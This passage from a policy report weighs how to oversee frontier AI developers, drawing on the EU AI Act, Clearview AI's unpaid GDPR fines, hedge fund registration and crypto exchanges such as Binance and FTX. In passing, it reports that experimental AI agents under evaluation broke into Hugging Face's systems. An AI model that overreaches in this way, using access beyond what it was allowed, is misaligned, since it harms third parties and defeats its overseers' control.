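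The best reply also comes from Recital 97, which says the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would quote that sentence, and the Commission would quote the next one, which says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's guidelines lean towards coverage, since they list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. Recitals and guidelines help courts interpret a law, but they can't create a duty that the articles don't support.

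Developers can also cite Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, regards this as the main exception for internal use. A model used only to help design the next model might qualify, and this is one of the internal uses that most worry safety researchers. If the model also writes code for the company's products, the developer would find it hard to argue that it is used solely for research. Article 2(8) separately excludes research and testing before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

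| Where and how a developer uses the model | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| Sold to customers in the EU | Yes, with risk duties that reach back into development |
| Used only internally, including by staff in Dublin | Arguably, once built into a system that those staff use |
| Run only in San Francisco, with results sent to staff in Dublin | Possibly, because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU |
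| Run and used only in San Francisco | Probably not |
| Under test, before any release or internal use | Probably not |

The experimental models that attacked Hugging Face were under evaluation, so they seem closest to the last row. The Commission could still ask OpenAI about its released models and the safeguards they share with the experimental ones. The Commission can evaluate models before release, as Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but only if the Act already covers them, because Article 92 doesn't mention release.

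The code requires a signatory's report on a released model to outline its plans for improving that model over the following six months, including any help it expects from other AI. The AI Office might learn from this that a stronger internal model exists, but not what it can do. The Act doesn't require a developer to report on its other models to sell one in Europe, so a developer with no European staff can sell a weaker model to millions of Europeans without reporting its most capable one to the Commission.

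### Clearview AI: fines without a way to collect them

The EU has already tried to enforce a law against an AI company with no presence in Europe. Clearview AI, based in New York, built a search engine from billions of photographs of faces that it copied from websites and social media. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get matching images with links to where they appeared. The people in the photographs never agreed to this, and many of them live in Europe.

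The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the Union, even if it sells nothing there. Several authorities decided that Clearview was monitoring people in this way and fined it. Britain, which kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, did the same.

| Country | Decision | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
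| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No payment publicly known |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal, with jurisdiction upheld in October 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No payment publicly known |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply | No payment publicly known |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | No payment publicly known |

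Clearview's fines in the four EU countries total €95.7 million, including the extra French penalty of €5.2 million. France had threatened to charge Clearview €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, so the extra penalty is equivalent to 52 days. It achieved no more than the original fine. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, and said that EU authorities had still not found a way to enforce their fines and bans.

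After the Dutch decision, Clearview's chief legal officer said that the company had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and did nothing that would bring it under the GDPR. He called the fine unenforceable. His legal argument is weak, because the GDPR covers monitoring as well as sales, but his prediction about enforcement has held up well. American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines, and Clearview had no European bank account or office for an authority to seize.

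The Italian authority also ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU. A company that doesn't accept that the law applies to it has little reason to obey that part of the order either, so the duty to appoint a representative is effective mainly with companies that already intend to comply.

Clearview contested its fine before a tribunal only in Britain, where it won at first. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's service was related to monitoring people in Britain, but cancelled the fine. All the company's clients were foreign law enforcement and national security bodies or their contractors, and the tribunal held that the regulation didn't cover their activities. The Information Commissioner, the British regulator, appealed. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that a private company doesn't fall outside the law merely because it serves foreign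 governments, and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. The ruling strengthens the regulator's claim to jurisdiction, but even if the regulator finally wins, it will have the same problem collecting the fine.

Authorities had more success with people they could reach. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. In the United States, where Clearview has its assets, people who sued mainly under an Illinois law on biometric data won a settlement in 2025 that gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value. The Dutch authority has said it is examining whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb's criminal complaint has a similar aim. An executive who might be arrested on a trip to Vienna could take the matter more seriously than a company that ignores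 regulators' letters.

### Why a developer with European customers is different

The earlier condition for honest reporting assumed that the state could collect its penalty. If q is the chance that it can, a developer reports truthfully when

p × q × F > G.

European authorities found Clearview's breaches easily, so p, the chance of detection, was high, and the fines were large for a company of its size. But q, the chance of enforcing those fines, was close to zero, so the expected cost of ignoring them was also close to zero, and bigger fines would not have helped.

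A frontier developer with paying customers in Europe usually has subsidiaries there, money in European banks, and business clients who owe it new payments each month. The Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of any EU country where it finds such assets. The developer also wants to keep selling in Europe. Clearview's L in the staying condition was roughly zero because it had already given up its European clients. The developer in the earlier example had $4 billion of profit at stake, so even a $600 million fine would not make leaving sensible.

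Google's conduct fits this account. In July 2026 the Commission fined it €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the power of large online platforms. etailment reported in September that Google had stopped favouring its other services in its European search results. Google may dispute the fines for years, but it still operates in the EU and can be fined again.

The difference comes from having European customers, which not all developers do. A foreign developer that releases a powerful model's weights for anyone to download, and earns nothing in Europe, is in much the same position as Clearview. If the model presents systemic risk, the Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply and the developer must appoint a representative, but it has no European sales to lose and may have nothing there to seize. It also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission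 could put pressure on European businesses that build products on the model, as Sweden did with its police, but officials would learn nothing from this about models the developer hasn't released.

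## Hedge funds: an earlier dispute over the same choice

American officials argued over whether to register hedge funds about twenty years before New York opened its register of AI developers. A hedge fund is a private investment pool, open mainly to wealthy people and institutions, that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. It keeps its positions secret because rivals could copy them or trade against them. Its legal home is easy to move because the fund is mostly contracts and accounts, so a manager can register it in the Cayman Islands without leaving New York.

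Officials could make hedge fund managers register and accept inspections, or they could rely on the banks that lent to the funds to scrutinize them. The United States introduced registration, dropped it after losing in court, and then restored it. Economists could therefore compare the same firms with and without supervision, which nobody can yet do for AI developers.

### How registration came, went and returned

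The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires firms that manage other people's money to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Act used to exempt advisers with fewer than 15 clients, and a hedge fund manager could count each fund as one client. A manager with ten funds and 800 investors therefore had only ten clients. The SEC noted in *Registration Under the Advisers Act of Certain Hedge Fund Advisers* that it had no authority to examine the records of exempt advisers.

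In July 2004 the SEC proposed to count investors instead of funds. Its staff estimated that 40% to 50% of hedge fund advisers had already registered, according to an SEC notice in LawFuel's *Registration Under the Advisers Act of Certain Hedge Fund Advisers* (2004). Dimmock and Gerken (2013) report in *Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* that 73% of the members of the industry's main association opposed the plan. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that SEC surveillance would detect irregularities, and expected any it did find to be "idiosyncratic and of mainly historic interest".

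The SEC adopted the rule in October 2004, with two of its five commissioners voting against it. In their dissent, the two agreed that the agency needed more information about hedge funds but rejected registration as the way to get it. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Approves New Rule Requiring the Registration of Investment Advisers* (2004) gives 1 February 2006 as the deadline for registering.

Registration came with real supervision, unlike New York's AI register. SEC examiners could visit an adviser and read its records, including internal emails. Advisers had to document how they calculated their returns, appoint a chief compliance officer, and keep clients' assets with a qualified custodian such as a bank. They had to file Form ADV, a public document covering their ownership, conflicts of interest and past legal trouble. The rule did not restrict what funds could buy or make them reveal their positions.

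Phillip Goldstein, a fund manager, challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down on 23 June 2006. The case depended on whether a fund's investors count as "clients" of its adviser. An adviser decides what the fund buys but doesn't give each investor personal advice. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DC Circuit Vacates SEC Rule Requiring Hedge Fund Managers to Register*, the court found that the SEC had "not adequately explained" why it could treat those investors as the adviser's clients. The SEC chose not to ask the full court to rehear the case, as Davis Polk's *Investment Management Regulatory Update* (2006) reported.

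The judges held that the SEC could not require hedge funds to register by redefining a word in an old statute. They did not hold that registration was bad policy. New York's DIGIT could lose in court for the same reason if it tried to create inspections by rule. In 2010, Congress removed the exemption for advisers with few clients through the Dodd-Frank Act, and most large hedge fund advisers had to register by March 2012.

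### What advisers must report now

The Dodd-Frank Act also led to Form PF, on which registered advisers to private funds confidentially report their funds' size, borrowing and exposures. Its main purpose is to help a council of federal regulators spot risks to the whole financial system, though the SEC (2026) says that it and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) also use the form to protect investors. Form PF adds a disclosure duty to registration, so the SEC knows which advisers should file and can examine an adviser whose figures look wrong.

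The agencies adopted a longer version of the form in February 2024, but advisers have never had to use it. The compliance date has moved from March 2025 to June 2025, October 2025, October 2026 and now 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for 2024 Form PF Amendments* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) explains that advisers can keep using the earlier version until then. In April 2026 the agencies proposed to drop much of the longer form and to exempt smaller advisers altogether. Mondaq's *SEC, CFTC Propose Streamlined Form PF* (2026) describes the proposal's expected effects.

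| Duty | Current threshold | Proposed threshold | Fall in number of advisers | Fall in assets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File Form PF at all | $150 million in private funds | $1 billion | About 43% | 2% |
| Report detailed hedge fund exposures | $1.5 billion in hedge funds | $10 billion | About 65% | 10% |

If these estimates are right, the regulators could exempt almost half the filers and lose very little information about the system as a whole. The high revenue thresholds in American AI laws rest on similar reasoning, but a developer's revenue is a worse guide to the damage it could do than a fund's assets are, since a developer with few customers may still have trained a dangerous model.

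The SEC has lost a second case about its authority over private funds. In August 2023 it adopted rules that would have required registered advisers to give investors quarterly statements of fees and performance and to have their funds audited annually. The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down all of the rules in June 2024, holding that the statutes the SEC cited did not authorise them. The SEC did not appeal and has not replaced them. Registration and Form PF survived because Congress had clearly authorised them.

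Foreign advisers can avoid registration if their link to the United States is small. An adviser qualifies if it has no place of business in the country, doesn't present itself to the American public as an investment adviser, and has fewer than 15 American clients and fund investors, who together account for less than $25 million of the assets it manages. A London manager with 12 American investors and $20 million of their money is exempt, but it would lose the exemption if one of them added $10 million. Another exemption lets some foreign managers take much more American money and file shorter reports with the SEC instead of registering, if they only advise private funds and manage less than $150 million from an American office. An adviser's duties therefore depend on both its customers and its location, and a foreign manager with no American office has lighter duties than a New York manager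 with the same investors.

### Supervising the lenders instead

For years the United States relied mainly on lenders to restrain hedge funds. The SEC largely held back from tougher rules even after the fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, according to a passage by the legal scholar Troy Paredes in beSpacific's *Appeals Court Rules Against SEC on Hedge Fund Oversight*.

Most hedge funds that borrow do so from a prime broker, a bank that also handles their trades and holds their securities. Suppose a bank lends $900 million to a fund with $1 billion of holdings. If the holdings fall by 15%, to $850 million, the fund's investors lose their entire $100 million and the bank loses $50 million. The bank therefore wants to know what the fund owns and how much it has borrowed elsewhere. If the fund looks too risky, the bank can lend only $800 million, and the same fall would then cost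 it nothing. Under indirect regulation, government supervisors make sure that banks check these risks and keep enough capital to cover losses if they misjudge them.

Supervising hedge funds through the banks that lend to them works well even when funds relocate. The authority doesn't have to find the fund, because a fund that wants to borrow goes to a bank. A fund that moves to the Cayman Islands still has to answer the bank's questions if it needs credit from New York or London. The bank sees trades and collateral every day, whereas an SEC examiner might visit every few years. The bank can also punish evasion within hours by demanding more collateral or ending the loan. Supervisors can concentrate on a few dozen large banks instead of thousands of funds.

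Long-Term Capital Management showed how lenders' scrutiny of a hedge fund could fail. Banks competed for the fund's business and lent on generous terms without insisting on full information about its positions. By 1998 the fund held assets worth more than 25 times its own capital. When it began to fail, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together, and 14 firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. A federal working group responded in 1999 mainly by urging lenders to be more careful and funds to disclose more. It didn't recommend direct regulation of hedge funds.

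Lenders made similar mistakes two decades later with Archegos, a firm that managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang. Archegos built very large positions in the shares of a few companies through contracts with several banks, each of which saw only its own contracts. Archegos lied to the banks about the rest, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. When the shares fell in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. An inquiry commissioned by Credit Suisse found that its staff had seen warning signs and failed to act on them.

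A regulator that receives reports from every fund could add up positions that each bank sees only in part. This is probably the best argument for a central reporting duty such as Form PF. But Archegos managed a family's money, and Dodd-Frank exempts such firms from registration, so it didn't have to file the form. Neither its lenders nor regulators using the register spotted its combined positions.

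### What the brief register revealed

Lenders might still have known enough about ordinary hedge funds to make registration redundant. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, tested this using the forms advisers filed by the February 2006 deadline, a few months before the court struck down the rule. They matched the forms to a commercial database of hedge funds, which gave a sample of 879 management companies and 2,299 funds.

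About 16% of the funds had managers who reported past legal or regulatory trouble, ranging from civil suits to criminal convictions. Conflicts of interest were much more common at these "problem" funds; 73% had a related firm that traded securities, compared with 24% of the others. The problem funds also had slightly lower returns, averaging 0.77% a month compared with 0.91%. The forms therefore contained information an investor would want. However, the share of managers with past trouble was about the same as among all registered investment advisers, which supported one of the industry's arguments.

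The researchers then looked for signs that lenders already had this information. Among funds that don't invest in other funds, problem funds borrowed on average a third less than the others, and this pattern predated the filings. They conclude that lenders could already tell the two groups apart. This is plausible, but managers with a troubled past might also have chosen to borrow less out of caution. The test is also little help in judging the danger in the Long-Term Capital Management case, where the lenders' main problem was not knowing how much the fund had borrowed from everyone else.

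Ordinary investors apparently did not use the same information. Brown and colleagues built a risk score from facts that the commercial database had recorded for years, choosing the combination that best matched the new forms. They checked whether money flowed more slowly into funds with bad scores between 1994 and 2005, and found no significant effect. The data cannot show whether investors didn't know about the risks or didn't care. The case for public disclosure is much stronger if they didn't know.

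Outsiders can also check a register for missing names, as Brown and colleagues did by comparing it with the commercial database. They found around 100 American management companies that seemed large enough to register but had no matching form. Some had probably shrunk or qualified for an exemption, and others may have been errors in the database. One missing company was Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund firm that collapsed in September 2006 after huge losses on natural gas. The study's main text treats Amaranth as legally required to file, but a footnote suggests that it claimed an exemption because it had fewer than 15 investors. In either case, its absence could have warned only those investors who checked the register.

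### Whether supervision made funds more honest

Dimmock and Gerken tested whether registration changed how funds behaved. They could not observe misreporting directly, so they looked for patterns in monthly returns that earlier research had linked to it. One pattern is suspiciously good results in December, when managers usually calculate their performance fees. Others are many tiny gains with hardly any tiny losses, and returns that barely move with those of similar funds. Honest funds sometimes show these patterns too, so the share of funds that show at least one is higher than the share that misreport.

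The sample included 1,022 advisers, of whom 627 had registered before the rule required it and 395 registered because of it. The researchers compared how the two groups' funds changed, so that anything affecting all hedge funds equally, such as a rising market, would cancel out. Before the rule, 53.4% of the newly registered advisers' funds had at least one warning sign. After the SEC proposed the rule, that share fell by 7.3 percentage points relative to the funds of advisers that had already registered, or about 14% of its earlier level.

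The court's decision provided another test by allowing the 395 advisers that had registered because of the rule to withdraw, and 119 did. Dimmock and Gerken followed the advisers' funds through four periods.

| Period | Legal position | Warning signs at funds whose advisers later withdrew, compared with long-registered advisers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2002 to June 2004 | No duty to register | 11.9 percentage points more common |
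| July 2004 to December 2006 | SEC proposes rule, adopts it and loses in court | No significant difference |
| January 2007 to June 2009 | No duty to register | Significantly more common again |
| July 2009 to December 2011 | Congress restores the duty, but the deadline has not arrived | No significant difference |

A simple trend can't easily explain a difference that vanishes, returns and vanishes again. But most of these advisers had not yet registered in the last period, so inspections cannot have directly caused the drop in warning signs. The researchers think the advisers were preparing for registration they expected. Foreign funds that the rule did not cover showed no change when it came in. The published version, *Regulatory Oversight and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (2016), also reports this result.

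The 119 advisers chose to leave, so registration may have constrained them more than it would constrain an average firm. They are still the most important group for a policymaker, because a voluntary register would have lost the advisers whose behaviour registration had improved, while keeping most of those that behaved much the same with or without it.

SEC examinations were probably one reason for the improvement. In the year after the rule, the agency examined 321 hedge fund advisers, sent deficiency letters to 294 of them, and uncovered 23 cases of fraud. One fraud in every 14 examinations is enough to worry a dishonest manager, even if many of the deficiencies were minor and the SEC examined the riskiest advisers first. Warning signs fell significantly among advisers close to an SEC office. They also fell by 14.7 percentage points where the local office had more experience with hedge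 funds and did not fall significantly where it had less, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Colleen Honigsberg studied the same changes in the law and attributes more of the improvement in reporting to disclosure. Funds had to say whether they followed certain governance practices, but they did not have to follow them. Honigsberg (2019) found that this requirement led funds to hire auditors or switch auditors, and that they then reported their performance more accurately. She says of the decrease in misreporting, in Columbia Business School's *Hedge Funds Clean Their Act*, that "the decrease is driven by disclosure requirements".

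The two explanations are compatible, because registered funds had to disclose more and faced inspections. A manager might hire a reputable auditor both to reassure investors and to prepare for an SEC visit. SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators, which might likewise encourage them to use better ones. It probably won't have this effect for internal models, which have no customers to ask who evaluated them.

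Hedge fund investors did respond to registration. After the rule, quarterly flows into newly registered funds were 5.7 percentage points higher. Funds whose advisers later withdrew from registration had outflows of 5.5 percentage points a quarter. Investors in the earlier study seemed to ignore subtle signs of risk, but they could easily see whether a manager had registered. Some proposals for an AI register would rely on buyers to respond in a similar way.

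### The same rules with fewer supervisors

Restoring registration for hedge funds added to the SEC's workload, so Congress moved midsize investment advisers from SEC to state oversight. These advisers manage between $25 million and $100 million, often for ordinary households. The move took place in January 2012 and did not change their duties to clients. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) used the move to study what happens when the supervisor changes under the same rules.

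The study used data from 2009 to 2014 to compare client complaints about the advisers that moved with complaints about similar advisers that stayed with the SEC. The share of advisers receiving a complaint in a given year rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points among those that moved, relative to those that stayed. Since only about 1% of advisers received a complaint in a typical year, this was an increase of 30% to 40%.

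Complaints rose most where state regulators had the fewest resources, and among advisers that were farther from their regulator or had drawn complaints before. They also rose more among advisers with less sophisticated clients, who were less likely to have noticed that the supervisor had changed. Complaints might also rise because a good state regulator encourages clients to come forward, but that is a less likely explanation for this pattern. The researchers conclude that weaker oversight led advisers to break their duties more often. The size of the effect is less certain, because the SEC's workload changed at the same time and may have affected the comparison group too.

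New York didn't examine investment advisers, so midsize firms there stayed under SEC oversight, as did those in Wyoming. When the researchers compared the transferred advisers only with midsize firms in these two states, they found the same rise in complaints.

The results of Charoenwong and colleagues suggest that an AI developer may also behave differently in two states with nearly identical laws if only one state has people who can check the developer's reports.

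### Avoiding the rule without moving

Changing a fund's legal home did little to avoid the 2004 rule, because the duty to register fell on the adviser. An adviser in New York had to register even if all its funds were in the Cayman Islands. To avoid registering by moving to London, it would also have had to reduce the number of Americans in its funds to fewer than 15.

Managers could avoid registration much more easily by lengthening their funds' lock-up periods. The rule exempted funds that locked up investors' money for at least two years, because the SEC did not intend to cover private equity and venture capital. Even so, few hedge funds made this change. Dimmock and Gerken cite research by Aragon, Liang and Park, which found that 2% of offshore funds and 0.5% of domestic funds appeared to have changed their lock-ups to avoid registration.

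When the court made leaving the register free, 30% of the newly registered advisers left and 70% stayed. They had already paid the initial costs, and investors had begun to expect registration. The SEC estimated the cost at $45,000 to register and $25,000 a year afterwards. The average fund in the Brown study had $187 million in assets and charged a management fee of 1.38%, so the annual cost would be about 1% of that fee:

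$25,000 ÷ (1.38% × $187 million) ≈ 1%.

The SEC's figures left out the salary of a compliance officer, which press reports at the time put at $200,000 to $750,000. For a manager with a single fund of the median size, $55 million, and the median fee of 1.5%, even the lowest salary would take about a quarter of the management fee. Some small managers could share a compliance officer or give the job to an existing employee, but the burden was still much heavier for them than for large firms. The American frontier AI laws largely avoid this problem by imposing their heaviest duties only on large developers.

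Foreign managers kept entering the American market after Dodd-Frank. Walsh, a lawyer writing in about 2017, reported that the number of foreign asset managers registering with the SEC had grown by 7.7% to 8.5% a year over the previous two years. Not all of them run hedge funds, and some American managers may have left over the same period. But the growth suggests that many foreign firms valued access to American investors more than avoiding the SEC.

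The European Union set its own rules for managers of hedge funds and other private funds in a 2011 directive, which took effect in July 2013. Larger managers in the EU need a licence. Managers elsewhere can sell to professional investors in many member states if they notify national authorities and file regular reports. A foreign manager that doesn't market its funds in the EU can still accept money from investors there who approach it on their own initiative, without taking on these duties.

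London managers warned during the negotiations that the directive would drive them abroad. Brevan Howard and BlueCrest, two of the largest, moved some traders to Geneva around 2010. But Britain was raising its top rate of income tax to 50% at the same time, and Geneva offered lower taxes, so their moves are poor evidence about the effect of regulation. Reliable counts of managers that relocated because of the American or European rules are hard to find. The available figures suggest that avoidance was limited, but they measure changes to lock-ups and registrations, not relocations.

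### Who bears the loss

Lenders had a reason to monitor hedge funds because the lenders' own money was at risk. AI developers also depend on a few large suppliers, especially cloud companies, and a government could require those suppliers to ask about safety before providing computing power. Like a prime broker, a cloud company could question a developer wherever the developer was legally based and could cut off service quickly.

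But its incentives would be much weaker. Suppose a developer owes a cloud company $500 million, and there is a 1% chance this year that an accident will do $10 billion of damage to other people and bankrupt the developer. If the cloud company recovers nothing, its expected loss is

1% × $500 million = $5 million,

whereas the expected damage to strangers is

1% × $10 billion = $100 million.

The cloud company would have no financial reason to spend more than $5 million to prevent the accident. If it made the developer pay in advance, it would have nothing at stake, just as a bank with enough collateral need not care whether a fund fails, though it might still worry about lawsuits or its reputation. Some cloud companies also own shares in developers or build frontier models themselves, and a shareholder may gain more from a developer's growth than it would lose on an unpaid bill.

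Hedge funds can also harm people who have no dealings with them. The Federal Reserve intervened over Long-Term Capital Management because officials feared that its collapse would damage markets in which many other people had money, and Form PF exists partly because of this risk. But most of a failed fund's losses fall on investors and lenders who chose to deal with it and could demand better terms. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face was not a lender that could have protected itself by withdrawing a loan.

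The evidence on hedge funds also came from the monthly returns that funds reported. Outsiders could look for suspicious patterns in these returns without seeing the trades, and regulators could use the same patterns to decide which funds to inspect. A developer produces no comparable public record for a model that only its employees use. It would therefore be harder for an AI supervisor to choose which developers to inspect, and for researchers to tell whether inspections worked.

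## Crypto exchanges: firms that did move

Crypto exchanges have relocated much more readily than hedge fund managers. A crypto exchange is an online market for digital currencies such as bitcoin, and most exchanges also store their customers' coins. An exchange needs software, a bank, and staff who can work almost anywhere. It can leave a market by blocking customers there. A frontier AI developer also has to consider scarce chips and export controls, so a strict rule would probably drive away a smaller share of developers than of exchanges.

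### New York's licence and the exchanges that left

In June 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services, which now also runs the state's AI register, finished its rules for crypto businesses. A business needs a licence, nicknamed the BitLicense, to exchange or store digital currency for others. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck notes that out-of-state companies also need one if they deal with people who live or do business in New York, so an exchange serving those customers could not avoid the requirement by having no office in the state.

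Applicants had to give details of their owners, finances, business plans and controls. Goodwin's *Digital Currency Perspectives* (2015) explained that they also had to supply fingerprints for everyone with access to customers' funds. This is awkward for a company whose engineers can reach the systems that store the coins. Once licensed, companies must hold enough capital, keep customers' assets safe and separate, pay for outside audits, and get approval before any material change to the business, according to *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castaneda, 2023). The department also examines each licensee at least once every two years.

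Existing businesses had 45 days to apply for a license. ShapeShift, which let people swap currencies without opening an account, stopped serving New York about a week after the department released the rules (Roberts, 2015, *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*). WAMC's *New York State BitLicense Triggers Exodus of Startups* (2015) named 11 companies that left, including Bitfinex, which handled almost 20% of the world's bitcoin trading, according to SiliconANGLE (2015). Other companies, including Gemini and Bitstamp, applied (The Paypers, *Bitcoin exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex to stop operating in New York*).

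| Exchange | Choice in 2015 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Left | Still did not serve New Yorkers ten years later |
| ShapeShift | Left | Never took a licence, and began winding up as a company in 2021 |
| Bitfinex | Left | Paid the state $18.5 million in 2021 |
| Coinbase | Stayed | Received a licence in January 2017 |
| Bitstamp | Applied | Received a licence in April 2019 |
| Gemini | Applied | Received a trust charter under state banking law in October 2015 |

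The $5,000 application fee was a minor part of the cost of applying, though the founder of one small exchange complained about it to SiliconANGLE. Bitstamp estimated its total cost of applying at about $100,000. Kraken said a licence came "at a price that exceeds the market opportunity of servicing New York residents". Kraken's offices were already in California, so it had nothing to move, and blocking New Yorkers cost it almost nothing. In the staying condition, C < M + L, this put M near zero, and Kraken judged that C was greater than L.

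Only four companies had a licence from the state after nearly three years, according to Wieczner (2018), who quotes ShapeShift's chief executive calling the scheme "an absolute failure". By the middle of 2020 the department had approved about 25 companies, counting those with trust charters. That year it introduced a conditional licence, which lets a newcomer start by working with a company that already has approval. PayPal received the first one. The rules remain in force, and new firms kept applying as the market grew, but the best-known companies that left did not return. Some of the damage came from delay rather than strict standards. Bitstamp waited almost four years for an answer, and the department could have decided much sooner without lowering its requirements.

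A company that left New York could still face legal action from the state. New York's attorney general investigated Bitfinex and concluded that it had kept trading with New Yorkers and had hidden the loss of about $850 million. In February 2021, Bitfinex and its affiliates settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop all trading with New Yorkers. The attorney general relied on the state's general anti-fraud laws, not the BitLicense.

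It is hard to say whether the licence protected New York's customers, because there are few good comparisons of losses by state. The best evidence that it did comes from FTX, which had no New York licence and did not open its American exchange to people in the state. FTX collapsed in November 2022, costing customers billions of dollars.

Two other failures that year reflect less well on New York's regulation. The attorney general alleged that Celsius, a crypto lender without a licence, had defrauded more than 26,000 New Yorkers. Gemini, which the department did supervise, ran a programme in which customers lent out their coins for interest. When the borrower stopped repaying, more than 230,000 people lost access to their coins, including at least 29,000 New Yorkers, according to the attorney general's lawsuit. New Yorkers made up about 13% of those affected, roughly twice their share of the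 American population. This may be because Gemini was based in New York, or because the state's approval made customers there less cautious. Gemini's customers got their coins back in 2024, after the authorities intervened.

### Binance: an exchange without a headquarters

Binance avoided having a home supervisor for years. Changpeng Zhao launched it from Shanghai in 2017, a few months before China banned crypto exchanges. It moved to Tokyo, but in March 2018 Japan's regulator warned it for operating without registration. Binance then announced a move to Malta. In February 2020 Malta's regulator said it had never authorised the company, and Zhao soon told interviewers that Binance's office was wherever he was.

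National regulators could do little about Binance when each had authority over only one part of the company. In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority concluded that Binance's British subsidiary was "not capable of being effectively supervised", after the subsidiary failed to answer some basic questions. The regulator could restrict the subsidiary, but British customers could still use the main website, which other Binance companies ran from abroad.

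American authorities had a stronger claim, because Binance's duties came from serving American customers and would have applied wherever it had its headquarters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, more of Binance's customers came from the United States than from any other country. Serving them meant the company had to register with FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, and run controls that would catch criminals, but it did neither.

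Binance could have avoided US regulation by giving up its American customers, and in 2019 it said it would. But employees phoned the most valuable ones and encouraged them to provide information suggesting they were outside the United States. Executives also planned to help them open new accounts through offshore companies. A company's claim to have left a market may be false, as New York also found with Bitfinex, so regulators need some way to check who its customers are.

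The authorities could also put pressure on Binance through the companies it relied on and through Zhao himself. An exchange of Binance's size depends on dollars and on companies that handle them. New York's financial regulator did not license Binance, for example, but it supervised Paxos, which issued a Binance-branded digital dollar with about $16 billion in circulation. In February 2023 it ordered Paxos to stop issuing it. Prosecutors could also charge Zhao personally. He lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle in November 2023 and pleaded guilty. If he had stayed away, he would have risked arrest in many other countries and much worse trouble for his company.

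Binance pleaded guilty the same day. It agreed to forfeit about $2.51 billion and pay a criminal fine of about $1.81 billion, or $4.3 billion in total. The Justice Department says that American users' trading had earned it more than $1.6 billion in profit. If all of that profit depended on breaking the law, the penalty would have deterred Binance only if it had thought its chance of being caught and made to pay, p × q, was above

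$1.6 billion ÷ $4.3 billion ≈ 37%.

Binance would have kept some of its American profit if it had followed the law, which lowers that figure. But its early growth helped it become the world's largest exchange, and that position was probably worth more than the profit on the American trades. The punishment came six years after the first violations, when Binance was already established in the market.

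Binance's plea agreement requires an independent compliance monitor for three years, and a separate settlement with the Treasury requires one for five years (Zagaris 2023, *Binance and CEO Guilty Pleas Result in $4 Billion Penalties*). A monitor works inside the company, reads its records and reports to the government. American officials therefore obtained continuing oversight of a foreign company that had avoided it everywhere else, but only once they could prove crimes.

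Zhao served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon did not cancel the company's guilty plea or return the money it paid, but it will make the threat of prison less frightening to the next executive who expects a friendly president. Binance has meanwhile started to accept home supervisors in places it chose itself. Abu Dhabi's financial regulator authorised three Binance companies in December 2025, and they took over the global platform the next month. In January 2026 Binance also applied for a European licence in Greece.

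### FTX: a registered exchange that failed

Unlike Binance, FTX chose a home jurisdiction and registered there. In September 2021 it moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, which had passed a law for digital asset businesses the year before. The Bahamian Securities Commission registered a subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, that month. Applicants had to show that they had suitable owners, managers and finances, controls against money laundering, and systems for protecting customers' assets. The commission could refuse any applicant that fell short, so registration was closer to a licence.

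FTX collapsed 14 months later. The commission has published little about what it examined in that time. By its own account, it discovered the problem on 9 November 2022, when Ryan Salame, an executive of the Bahamian subsidiary, told it that customers' assets might have gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned mainly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The commission froze the subsidiary's assets the next day and asked a court to appoint a liquidator. That was quick, but by then journalists had been writing about Alameda's finances for a week, and customers had been rushing to withdraw their money.

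Paperwork alone would not have revealed the fraud at FTX. The balance a customer sees on an exchange's website is a database entry, and it looks the same whether or not the coins exist. FTX's software let Alameda's account fall far below zero, so Alameda could withdraw other customers' money. To catch this, an examiner would have had to add up everything FTX owed its customers and compare the total with the coins and cash it held. Customers were short by about $8 billion, a gap that would have been obvious only to someone who could see both figures.

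The Bahamian commission supervised only one of the more than 100 companies in the FTX group. Most customers had contracts with a different FTX company, in Antigua, and Alameda was a separate business.
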